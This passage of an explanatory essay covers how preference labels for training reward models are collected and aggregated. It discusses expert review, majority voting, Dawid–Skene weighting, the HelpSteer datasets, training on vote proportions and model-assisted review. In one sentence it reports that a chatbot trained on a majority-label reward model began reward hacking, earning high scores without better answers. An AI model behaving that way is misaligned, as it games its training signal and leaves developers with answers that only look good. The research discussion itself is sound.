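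Supporters of a single standard can accept all this. They can reply that somebody's judgment fills the gaps under any system, and if it isn't Marta's it will be Dan's and Priya's. When labels average many raters' unstated standards, critics have no written rule to dispute. Buyl and colleagues had to work backward from such labels to the standards behind them, using GPT-4o to judge which response each of 21 principles from another project favored. In a dataset from Anthropic, which had largely left raters to their own intuitions, human labels went against the principles in 28.9% of the cases where the principles didn't conflict. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure for overall preferences was 14.4%. The comparison doesn't show that written guidelines caused the difference, because the datasets contain different prompts and responses, and neither group of raters had been told to follow those 21 principles.

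InstructGPT is an example of how written instructions can both cause a problem and make it easier to fix. When a user asked what would happen if you fired a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had instructed raters to reward "epistemic humility". That instruction had probably pushed many raters in the same direction, but because it was written down, the researchers could identify it as a possible cause and change it.

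This advantage depends on who can read the standard. Röttger and colleagues say explicit guidelines let people review and challenge the belief behind a dataset, yet outsiders have learned about several commercial guidelines only through leaks. Priya can dispute Marta's sentence about everyday purchases, but the chatbot's users can't if they never see it. Röttger and colleagues also warn that choosing one belief can shut out minority views if marginalized people have no part in the choice. They recommend hiring annotators with varied backgrounds even when everyone must follow the same rules.

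Dai and colleagues worried that aiming for full agreement would introduce the researchers' biases. This concern fits a moderate version of the view, in which reviewers insist on agreement only where the guidelines are clear. Judging by their figures, they may have worked this way. If two raters each match a researcher's independent label 90% of the time, they must match each other at least 80% of the time, but these raters agreed on only 69% of helpfulness judgments. Either the vendor's quality team corrected many labels before the researchers saw them, or the researchers approved labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

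## The case for more independent labels

Marta settled the necklace comparison alone, so if she was wrong, the label was wrong. The team could instead take a majority vote of five independent raters. Supporters argue that several ordinary raters' judgments, combined by a good rule, can replace a senior reviewer's. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) say that bringing in higher-level experts or expert answer keys is inefficient, because experts are subject to the same human uncertainty as everyone else and take far more time and money.

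Voting can produce the right label only if there is one, so the examples below assume that the guidelines determine it. The next section covers comparisons where raters simply have different tastes.

### How a majority can beat its members

Suppose each rater picks the right response 75% of the time and the raters' mistakes are independent. Knowing that Dan got a comparison wrong then tells you nothing about whether Priya did. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or if exactly two are:

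0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.844

The 3 appears because any one of the three could be the rater who is wrong. A majority of five is right if five, four or three of its members are:

0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² ≈ 0.896

So three votes raise accuracy from 75% to 84.4%, and five raise it to 89.6%. If Marta is right nine times in ten, five ordinary raters are about as good as she is. The gains shrink as more votes are added, and seven votes reach 92.9%. The gains are also much smaller when raters are weak. If each rater is right 60% of the time, five votes reach only 68%.

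Purificato and colleagues prove that no rule for combining votes does better than a simple majority if raters are independent and equally reliable and neither answer is too common. For raters with a 25% error rate, A must be the right answer on between 25% and 75% of items. Preference labeling should easily meet this condition if the software shuffles which response appears as A. A more complex rule can then help only if some raters are better than others or make different kinds of mistakes.

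### When most raters make the same mistake

The weak point in the case for more labels is the assumption that raters' errors are independent. Suppose that one comparison in ten is between a polished answer containing a false claim and a plainer, correct one. If raters choose correctly on only 30% of these comparisons and on 80% of the rest, their accuracy still averages 75%.

| Type of comparison | One rater | Three votes | Five votes |
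|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (90% of the batch) | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| Polished but false answer (10%) | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Whole batch | 75% | 82.8% | 86.4% |

Extra votes make the labels on the polished false answers worse, because they make the choice most raters favor more likely to win. In a batch of 2,000 comparisons, a single rater would correctly label about 60 of the 200 that include a polished false answer, and a majority of five would correctly label about 33. Adding still more raters would leave accuracy on the whole batch at about 90%.

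*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on combining fallible judgments, proves the general result. As voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judging by how steady its vote share is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ),

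where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their mistakes. In the example above, γ is 0.12. That sounds low, but it makes five raters worth 3.4 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only about eight.

Some evidence suggests that raters do meet comparisons like these. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers' judgments produced an Elo score (the rating used in chess) of 955 for short answers with several major factual errors and 963 for short correct answers. This gap implies that a worker would choose the correct answer about 51% of the time, and taking the majority of five independent votes would raise this only to about 52%. Experts were much better at finding the factual errors, though they missed some. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that factual errors affected people's overall scores much less than refusals to answer did.

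Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 266 common misconceptions. For each, five crowd workers chose between a response that corrected it and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The workers couldn't look anything up, so raters who can check facts should do better. AI models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

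A different voting rule can catch some of these errors. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, asked three crowd workers whether a text was factually consistent with its source. Besides a majority vote, they tried a strict rule that marked the text inconsistent if even one worker objected. If each of three raters has a 30% chance of noticing a false claim, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. But if each also objects to 10% of sound answers, the strict rule rejects 27% of them. Nahum and colleagues also checked the crowd's work by hand and sent rejected items out again, so the workers' votes didn't replace review.

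Supporters of voting can fairly say that Marta has blind spots too. If she is too fond of short answers, all her rulings will tend to favor them, and there is no second vote to correct the bias. The case for a senior reviewer is strongest when she knows something the raters don't, such as the right dose of a drug, or has time to look it up.

A team's own procedures can also make its labels less independent. Five votes give little more information than one if four raters copy the most confident person in a consensus meeting. Raters trained on the same badly written guideline will probably misread it in the same way, even if they never speak to each other.

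### Weighing raters by their mistakes

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They were working on patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things. Their method goes back and forth between two estimates:

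1. Guess the true label of every item. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes a majority vote as the common starting point.
2. Treat those guesses as true and work out each rater's error pattern, meaning how often the rater gives each label when a particular label is correct.
3. Use the error patterns to recalculate how likely each label is for every item.
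4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

The names of preference labels affect which rater biases the method can detect. If the software shuffles the responses, "A" and "B" indicate only screen position, so the method can only detect raters who favor one side. Recording each vote as "shorter" or "longer" lets it detect raters who favor long answers.

#### One round by hand

Suppose Marta has added her rule that the shorter answer should win unless it mentions none of the factors the choice depends on. Dan, Priya and a third rater, Tom, then judge 20 comparisons about everyday purchases.

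| Comparisons | Dan | Priya | Tom | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | short | short | short | short |
| 4 | short | long | short | short |
| 4 | short | short | long | short |
| 9 | long | long | long | long |
| 1 (leather or canvas bag) | short | long | long | long |

The majority vote gives ten "short" labels and ten "long" ones. If we treat these as correct, Dan was right on all ten "short" comparisons, while Priya and Tom each wrongly chose "long" on four of them, or 40%. On the ten "long" comparisons, Priya and Tom were always right and Dan was wrong once, or 10%.

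Now recalculate the label for the bag. For each possible answer, multiply its share of all the labels, here 0.5, by the chance that each rater would have voted as they did:

short: 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08

long: 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.05

The probability of "short" is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.05), or 62%, so one round overturns the majority. Priya and Tom often choose "long" by mistake, so their two votes are weak evidence, while Dan rarely chooses "short" by mistake. A second round raises the probability to 84% and a third to 93%, which is far more confidence than 20 comparisons justify. Each round estimates the raters' reliability from the previous round's guess about the bag, then uses that estimate to update the guess.

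Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a similar example in which two of three annotators choose one category and the model gives it a probability of only 11%. They also point out that an annotator whose votes are unrelated to the right answer gets no weight. This is useful for a developer worried about raters who click at random.

#### What the method cannot fix

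Shared mistakes can defeat this method too. Suppose all three raters correctly choose "short" on ten comparisons and "long" on five. On the last five, Priya and Tom wrongly choose "long" and Dan correctly chooses "short". The majority vote makes Priya and Tom look perfect and Dan look wrong on half the "long" comparisons, and further rounds don't correct this.

The standard model assumes that raters err independently for a given true label. Passonneau and Carpenter describe an exception from a project to mark names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. To find out that Dan was right, the team would need evidence other than the votes, such as a checked fact or a test item with a known answer.

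Dawid–Skene can help a lot when errors are mostly individual. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With three labels per item, a majority vote recovered 81.2% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.2%. Without the two bad annotators, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points, so a team that has already removed its worst raters has less to gain from the method.

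### The HelpSteer datasets

Between 2023 and 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia released a series of public datasets for training reward models, moving from one label per item to several. In the first, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a single annotator scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. The roughly 200 annotators, hired through Scale AI, had to take a training course that ended with a test on 35 responses, and Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews.

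*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 annotators for the next dataset and had at least three of them score each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the response. Scale AI still gave each annotation at least two human reviews, so the extra labels did not replace review.

Agreement on helpfulness, measured with a weighted Cohen's kappa that penalizes large gaps more than small ones, started at 0.465. The team and Scale AI then clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, kept only the three closest scores for each response, and removed annotators who were untrusted or often disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. In total, the project discarded about half of its annotations.

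The rise to 0.706 reflects both clearer guidelines and the removal of awkward scores, so it doesn't show how much the annotators improved. The effect of filtering is clearer in a companion dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Filtering raised it without changing any judgments. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping pairs on which those three still differed by more than two points brought it to 0.843, and then removing pairs whose average rounded to zero brought it to 0.878.

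Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied the same approach to more than 40,000 comparisons, including specialist work on science, code and 13 languages other than English. Over 6,400 people took part. Each comparison again got three to five independent labels. The team kept the three that agreed most and dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. The final weighted kappa was 0.890, which the researchers credit to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering.

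#### Why dropping outliers raises agreement

If five raters choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will pick the same response. A team that keeps three matching votes and discards the other two will have 100% agreement, but the label will be right only half the time.

Even with competent raters, keeping only matching votes raises agreement without making the majority label more accurate. Two independent raters who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of comparisons, which gives a kappa of 0.25 if each response is the better one half the time. If a team collects five votes per comparison and keeps only three that match, kappa rises to 1, but the majority label doesn't change and its accuracy stays at 89.6%.

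On a finer scale, dropping an outlier can change the label. Scores of −3, 1, 1 and 1 average to zero, but without the −3 they average to 1, a slight preference for the second response. The new label is better if the −3 was a misclick, but worse if it came from the only person who noticed a false claim.

The researchers had reasons for filtering besides a higher kappa. HelpSteer2-Preference aimed to keep outliers from distorting the average and to avoid training on pairs without a confident preference estimate. HelpSteer3-Preference adds that a wide spread suggests either that the task was too subjective or that some annotators missed something important. HelpSteer2 set the two-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data, and acknowledges that some of the differences came from personal preference.

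Dropping whole comparisons can make the remaining labels more accurate, unlike dropping single votes. If five independent raters are each right 75% of the time, a three-to-two majority is also right only 75% of the time. Discarding those splits removes about 35% of the comparisons and raises the accuracy of the majority label from 89.6% to 97.6%.

But the filter is much less effective against mistakes that raters share. Of the polished false answers that each rater judges correctly only 30% of the time, 53% would pass with at least four votes for the wrong response and only 3% with at least four for the right one, yet the labels that pass would look especially reliable.

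Results from trained reward models are encouraging but don't settle how much the extra labels helped. In the HelpSteer2 paper, the same base model scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. HelpSteer2 also used different prompts, and its responses came from stronger models, so some of the gain may have come from those changes.

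## The case for keeping disagreement

The HelpSteer teams dropped the votes that fitted worst with the rest, which makes sense if those votes are mistakes. But if five raters judge the necklace comparison and three choose the short answer, B, the two who choose the long one may like thorough answers, as many of the chatbot's users do. If so, the comparison has no single right label, and recording only "B" discards the two raters' preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that researchers have yet to settle what a combined label measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable.

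Training can make the loss of disagreement worse. A chatbot learns to write whatever scores highest, so a preference that 60% of raters share can shape nearly all of its answers. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

### Why raters split

Zhang and colleagues classified the causes of disagreement between raters. They drew up ten categories, grouped into four classes, from 100 comparisons on which raters disagreed in MultiPref, which has four raters per comparison, and 100 in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 more from each dataset.

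| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
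| Refusals | Limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A comparison can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Length is the most common cause in both datasets.

The figures give decent support to the researchers' view that rater error plays a minor part, but the samples are small and the sorting was a matter of judgment. The three researchers' kappa was just under 0.6 on each dataset. They also worked only from the comparisons, where a reader can see that one answer is longer than the other but not that a tired rater skipped its last paragraph, so this method probably undercounts carelessness. Even so, up to a quarter of the splits involved a response with something wrong in it.

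### Whether the same comparisons always divide people

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, labeled the same data several times to separate the effects of the items, the annotators and the question. They took 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 graduate students. Two students judged each item in two formats. They rated each response from 1 to 5, and they also chose between the responses and marked how much better their choice was.

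Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, but the disputed items changed. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that they were the same items.

To vary the annotators, Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the data. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, and the items that were ambiguous among the models had an overlap of less than 0.07 with those that were ambiguous among the students. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about current models.

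The students matched their own preferences across formats 60% of the time, but they never repeated a format, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency. That figure isn't far below the 68% for the chatbot users who repeated identical comparisons, though the two studies measured different things. Still, a three-to-two split evidently depends on who judged the responses and what the form asked, as well as on the responses themselves.

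### The descriptive approach

A team that wants to learn how people differ can collect labels descriptively, with each rater giving a personal view. Reviewers then don't overrule choices, and they treat low agreement as a finding about people rather than a sign of poor work. They can still check that raters paid attention, as the Community Alignment project did. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept their instructions generic, asking students to judge "quality" without defining it.

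Recruitment matters much more under this approach, because the raters stand in for users. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, aiming for a balance of gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Agreement within each group was also low, so these traits explain only part of the disagreement.

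Marta's eight raters cannot represent millions of users, particularly if she hired them because they agreed with her. Keeping their disagreements would mostly record the tastes of one small team.

### Storing every vote

The simplest way to keep a three-to-two split is to store all five votes. A useful record also includes who cast each vote, how the question was worded, whether the form allowed ties, and any reasons the raters gave. Keeping these details adds little expense once the team has paid for the votes. A team that stores only the majority label, which it could have computed from the votes at any time, cannot recover the individual votes later. Zhang and colleagues could study splits in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 only because the datasets' creators had kept the individual labels, which earlier public versions left out.

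### Training on the proportion

A team can also train the reward model on the share of raters who chose B, here 0.6, instead of on the majority label. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss,

L = −[t × ln p + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)],

where t is the target and p is the reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers B, from the Bradley–Terry formula. With a majority label, t is 1 and the loss is simply −ln p. With the proportion, it is −(0.6 × ln p + 0.4 × ln(1 − p)).

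| B's lead in score | Predicted chance of B | Loss with target 1 | Loss with target 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 0.010 | 1.848 |

With a target of 1, the loss keeps falling as B's lead grows, so training keeps widening the lead. With a target of 0.6, the loss is lowest when B leads by 0.41, and a confident prediction gives a higher loss than no preference.

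Copying a comparison five times, with three copies labeled B and two labeled A, gives the same average loss as training on the 3-to-2 proportion directly. A team can therefore train on proportions without changing its software by keeping each vote as a separate label.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) tested fractional targets with simulated raters. A strong reward model supplied the "true" probability for each comparison, and the researchers generated labels from it. A small Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench after training on two-way labels, 81.0% with five-level labels, and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. The simulated raters were never careless or misinformed, so these gains show how much finer labels could help at best. Training only on ties failed, with accuracy below 50%, because a model can satisfy every target of 0.5 by giving all responses the same score.

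#### Results with human votes

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on real vote splits. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side and dropped even splits, which excluded the most contested comparisons from training. The table gives their RewardBench results for several pairs of models. The models in each pair were trained on the same comparisons, one with vote proportions and the other with majority labels. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

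| Training data | Parameters | Accuracy: proportions | Accuracy: majority | Brier: proportions | Brier: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |

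Proportions gave better probabilities in four of these five pairs and better accuracy in three. They may therefore be more useful for keeping a reward model from being overconfident than for helping it identify the better answer. That could matter later in training. When Fang and colleagues used their reward models to train a small chatbot, the version trained with the majority-label reward model soon began reward hacking, earning high scores without writing better answers. The version trained with the proportion-based reward model resisted this better.

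Ali and colleagues trained seven chatbots directly on people's ratings, without a reward model. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. However, there were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, so keeping them all gives about three times as many labels as keeping one per response. Unless the training sets were the same size, some of the gain could come from having more data. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a chatbot better represents the differences among its raters.

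#### What a single score leaves out

A small lead for B can mean that everyone found the answers nearly equal, or that three people loved B and two hated it. A reward model with one score per response can't distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models gave less decisive predictions on comparisons that strongly divided raters. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1, a model trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored 0.46, and one trained on every vote scored 0.44.

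A model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each response did better, at 0.62, and picked the preferred response just as well. However, 0.62 is still too low for the model to replace asking several people.

Votes alone don't determine the spread, either. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every average and every spread predicts the same votes. They addressed this by adding a rough grade for each response, equivalent to good, normal or bad. Accuracy rose in most of their tests, but stronger AI models supplied the grades, which may account for much of the gain. A labeling team could ask its raters for similar grades.

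Halpern and colleagues instead trained up to eight reward models together so that the share of models preferring a response would match the share of raters who preferred it. When raters split three to two, a single model that always picks one response is off by at least 0.4, while five equally weighted models can match the split exactly. On all four of their datasets, groups of two to four models matched the raters' votes better than the best possible single model of that kind. A developer could use such a group to show users several answers, let them choose a style, or vary the answers at random.

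### Marking the comparison as contested

A team can also mark the necklace comparison as "contested". It might then leave the comparison out of training, or use it to teach the chatbot to ask what the user wants. It might also leave the comparison out of tests, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for general benchmarks.

One argument for keeping disagreement is that AI judges, models that compare other models' responses, usually pick a winner even when people split. In tests from 2024, a judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref comparisons that divided people, about the same as its 73% rate when people agreed on a preference. It also picked a winner in 43% of the comparisons that people agreed were ties. When raters split over whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge favored the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

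This can penalize a developer for following its own policy. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, that their model rated most divisive. In six of them, the request was unclear and one chatbot asked for clarification, but that response lost in five of the six.

Which items raters dispute depends on the question they are asked, so a "contested" mark should record which form they used. The mark also shouldn't be permanent, since a new guideline may settle the disagreement.

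### Carelessness, missing facts and the need to choose

Defenders of a single label can reply that many splits have nothing to do with values. Five independent raters who are each 75% accurate split three to two about a third of the time, even when one response is plainly right. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which argues for preserving minority judgments about hate speech, concedes that a two-to-one split could come from one annotator misreading the post.

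Careless votes can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who contradicted themselves more often were more permissive about harmful content. Using only the most consistent annotators changed the majority label on 17 prompts. A team that keeps every vote as if it were a sincere opinion may therefore train a reward model that scores harmful content higher than its careful raters would.

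Raters who lack relevant facts are a more serious problem. If 70% of raters choose a polished answer with the wrong drug dose, training on that proportion still teaches the reward model to favor the answer, though less strongly than training on the majority label would. The disagreement is about fact rather than taste, so the label should follow the 30% who are right.

A product also has to respond when a user asks a question. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. An accurate answer, a referral to a doctor and a reassuring answer may each be best, depending on which principle comes first. If the developer doesn't set that order, its raters will set it one comparison at a time. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population's views.

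This is a good argument for choosing a behavior, but not for deleting the votes. A developer that decides on short answers can still keep the record that two in five raters preferred long ones, and use it to estimate how many people the decision may disappoint.

### A test for sorting disputes

A team can sort many of its disputes by giving the original raters more evidence or a clearer guideline and checking whether their votes change. The raters judge the comparison again independently.

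For a dispute about drug doses, raters would first see the official dosing leaflet. If nearly all of them then pick the same response, they disagreed because they lacked facts, and the new label should replace the old one. If the leaflet changes little, the team can restate an existing guideline, such as the one about explaining all the options on medical questions. Agreement at that point suggests some raters had misread or forgotten the rule. If raters still disagree after both steps, the team should keep the disagreement.

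Some people will change their votes for no reason when they judge a comparison again, so a control group should rejudge the same comparisons without seeing the evidence or the rule. The effect of the evidence or the rule is how much more often votes change in the group that saw it than in the control group.

A new rule, such as Marta's preference for the shorter answer, needs different treatment because it doesn't make earlier votes wrong. No leaflet or existing rule could have settled the necklace comparison, so the three-to-two split should stay on record beside her ruling.

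## The case for letting models do part of the review

Asking raters to judge a disputed comparison again helps only when the team knows about the dispute. Most of the 2,000 comparisons in Marta's weekly batch go to a single rater, so a wrong label usually has no second label to contradict it. Marta has time to check only 100 comparisons. A language model could read the whole batch, and supporters of model review want it to do so first and leave Marta the labels that need a person.

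The model can be useful here even if it judges less well than Marta, as long as the labels it picks out are wrong more often than average. If 6% of the batch is wrong, 100 random labels will contain about six errors. If the model picks the 100 labels instead and 40 are wrong, Marta fixes nearly seven times as many errors in the same time. The model would still miss about 80 errors among the other 1,900 labels.

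### Flagging unlikely labels

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a flagging method that starts from a model's labels. A team could run the same check on raters' labels.

1. Have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label every comparison according to written criteria.
2. Train a reward model on those labels.
3. For each comparison, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, and sort the comparisons by this gap.
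4. Automatically reverse the labels with the most negative gaps, and have people label the comparisons just above them.
5. Train a new reward model on the people's labels, each repeated four times, together with the GPT-4o labels that have large positive gaps. Leave out many of the doubtful ones in between, then return to step 3.

Suppose GPT-4o chose a response with the wrong drug dose, and the reward model scores that response 1.2 and the rejected one 2.0. The difference is −0.8, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 31% probability for the recorded label. The probability is low because GPT-4o chose the correct dose in most similar comparisons. If GPT-4o had usually made the same mistake, the reward model would have learned it too and given the wrong labels a high probability.

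On Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o's labels alone gave 74.7% accuracy on held-out comparisons. Human labels for 6% of the data, or about 9,700 comparisons, raised this to 89.6%. On OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label added about 16 times as much accuracy as one on a randomly chosen comparison in the first dataset, and about five times as much in the second.

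Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure without human labels, starting from a weaker model's labels. After five rounds, accuracy on the Anthropic data rose from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when people took part. With human labels, accuracy reached only 75.8% when the researchers neither repeated those labels nor left out doubtful model labels.

A team with real reviewers should expect smaller savings than these, because the "human" labels came from the existing datasets and the researchers had edited them first. They trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the Anthropic data and 20% of the Reddit data. This removed many of the judgments that are hard for a reward model to predict. The edited labels then served as both the human corrections and the standard for measuring accuracy.

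The researchers defend the editing with a test of chatbots trained on each version. On the Anthropic data, the chatbot trained on edited labels beat a baseline 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the one trained on the originals. But the judge was another language model. Even if the edits helped on average, some of the original labels that were reversed were probably correct or sincere minority preferences.

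### Routing comparisons before anyone labels them

A flag is useful only after a comparison has been labeled. A router decides before labeling whether a comparison goes to a person or a model, so the team doesn't pay people to label easy ones.

The router in *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) gives each item two weights. The first reflects how much a human label would teach the model, and the second reflects how likely the model is to get the item wrong. The router multiplies them and sends items with a high product to an expert. The first weight counts for less as the model sees more human labels.

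With the same number of expert labels, this router beat the best rival method by an average of 0.50% in judging whether film reviews were positive, 4.86% in completing a database of word relations and 4.54% in tagging scientific papers. All three tasks had recorded answers to learn from. Preferences are harder to route, because a model and a rater may disagree on the necklace comparison without either being wrong. A router trained only on Marta's labels will learn where the model departs from her taste.

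### A small human set that guides the models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* has people do their work at the start. The project collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs. The pairs already had labels, so the project was in effect a review of other people's data. It kept 26 million pairs.

#### What the people did

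A model wrote notes on each pair before a person saw it. The notes covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted, and a guideline for that pair. People checked 500 sets of notes and found the task type right in 96.2% of them and the objectivity rating right in 87.4%.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, then judged pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and they had a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the decision themselves. They began with objective, uncontroversial pairs, and discarded a pair if they couldn't tell which response was better. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The paper calls these human-verified labels "gold" and the models' labels "silver".

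#### What the model judges did

The first stage had eight rounds. In each, the researchers trained a reward model on silver labels and tested it on gold ones. Wherever it did badly, they looked for similar pairs that nobody had reviewed. A gold pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight new pairs. If the reward model was right, the number depended on its confidence p in the right answer:

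k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.

At 70% confidence, for example, k is 3. This concentrated the next round of labeling on the reward model's weak spots.

Several language models then judged the new pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar pairs with their gold labels, and each model answered repeatedly. Software shuffled the order of the two responses, combined each model's answers, and then merged the results across models.

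The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without any new human labels. The researchers kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it, and otherwise let the model judges decide. They also trained a second reward model on gold labels alone. Another filter kept a pair only if its label matched that model and either the judges or the first reward model.

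When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels that this pair of reward models kept and 92% of those it reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%.

#### How much the human part contributed

In an experiment on the first round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average score on reward model tests by 0.1 points, while human review raised it by 2.3. In a longer comparison across all eight rounds of the first stage, the full method reached 83.0 and a version without human guidance ended between 74 and 75.

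Another experiment varied what the people had in front of them.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the model's notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and that difference alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from people working without help is too small to mean much. Most of the benefit came from people who could look things up and had models to help them. This is good evidence for combining people and models, but it only weakly supports hiring more unaided raters.

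The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers suspect their limited ability partly explains the poor result without people. They also concede that the protocol may not capture minority preferences, because annotators followed a guideline for each pair instead of recording their own taste.

### Giving a model a vote

A simpler design counts a model as one more rater. If each comparison already has two raters, the model's vote matters only when they disagree, so the model adjudicates every dispute.

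The Skywork researchers measured how often different methods matched their gold labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

If the gold labels are right and mistakes are independent, two such people plus an unguided model would get 88.7% of objective pairs right, compared with 90.5% for three people. On subjective pairs, the figures would be 80.7% and 85.5%. An unguided model is therefore a fairly good substitute for a third rater on objective pairs, but a poorer one on subjective pairs.

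A team can also use the model only to flag comparisons for human review. If the model's choice differs from the first labeler's, the comparison goes to a second person, and the model's choice never enters the data. This costs more, but a model's odd preferences can then affect which labels people check without deciding any of them.

### Judgments that models handle badly

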